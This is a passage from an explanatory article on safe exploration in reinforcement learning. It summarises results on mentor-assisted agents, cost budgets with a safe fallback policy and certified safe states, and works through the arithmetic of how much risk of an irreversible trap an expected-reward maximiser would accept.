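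Some approaches assume that knowledge transfers between similar states, instead of assuming a list of environments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that some such assumption is necessary. If two states look alike but the same action is safe in one and fatal in the other, the agent may not ask for help. The paper's guarantee is also weak when similarity is measured over many dimensions. With n dimensions, regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is about 530,000 for n = 10 and a million steps, ignoring constants.

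Recent algorithms combine optimistic exploration with a safe policy to fall back on. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a budget for harm, which is called cost. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. With a budget of 10 and a cost of 6 so far, it proceeds if the estimate is 3 and switches to the safe policy if it is 5. The agent trains for reward in a learned simulator, where it can make mistakes before acting in the real environment.

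Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode, and tested the method on a real robot. But the budget limits expected cost, which still allows a small chance of serious harm. The proof also assumes a safe starting policy, resets between episodes and a set of models that contains the true dynamics. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a stricter rule that lets the agent enter only states it has certified as safe. Its final policy is nearly optimal only among policies that stay in the safe region.

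### How much risk to accept

The theorems show that no agent can be both safe and successful in every environment, and that help from a mentor can replace some dangerous experiments. They don't determine which disasters a model class should include, whether a mentor should be trusted or how large β should be. Cohen and Hutter's argument for using their pessimistic agent instead of plain imitation is partly informal. They expect the agent to outperform human mentors because people often overlook patterns that are 99% certain to be real.

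Even with known probabilities, the right choice depends on how bad the trap is. Suppose an unknown action will either give a reward of 0.9 per step or lead to a trap, while the familiar action gives 0.5 per step. If the trap gives 0, an agent that maximises expected reward should accept up to a 44% chance of falling into it. If the trap gives −30 per step, as in the grid experiment, the limit is 1.3%. If permanent disaster is assigned a reward of zero, the agent will take risks that few people would accept, even if its model of the environment is correct.
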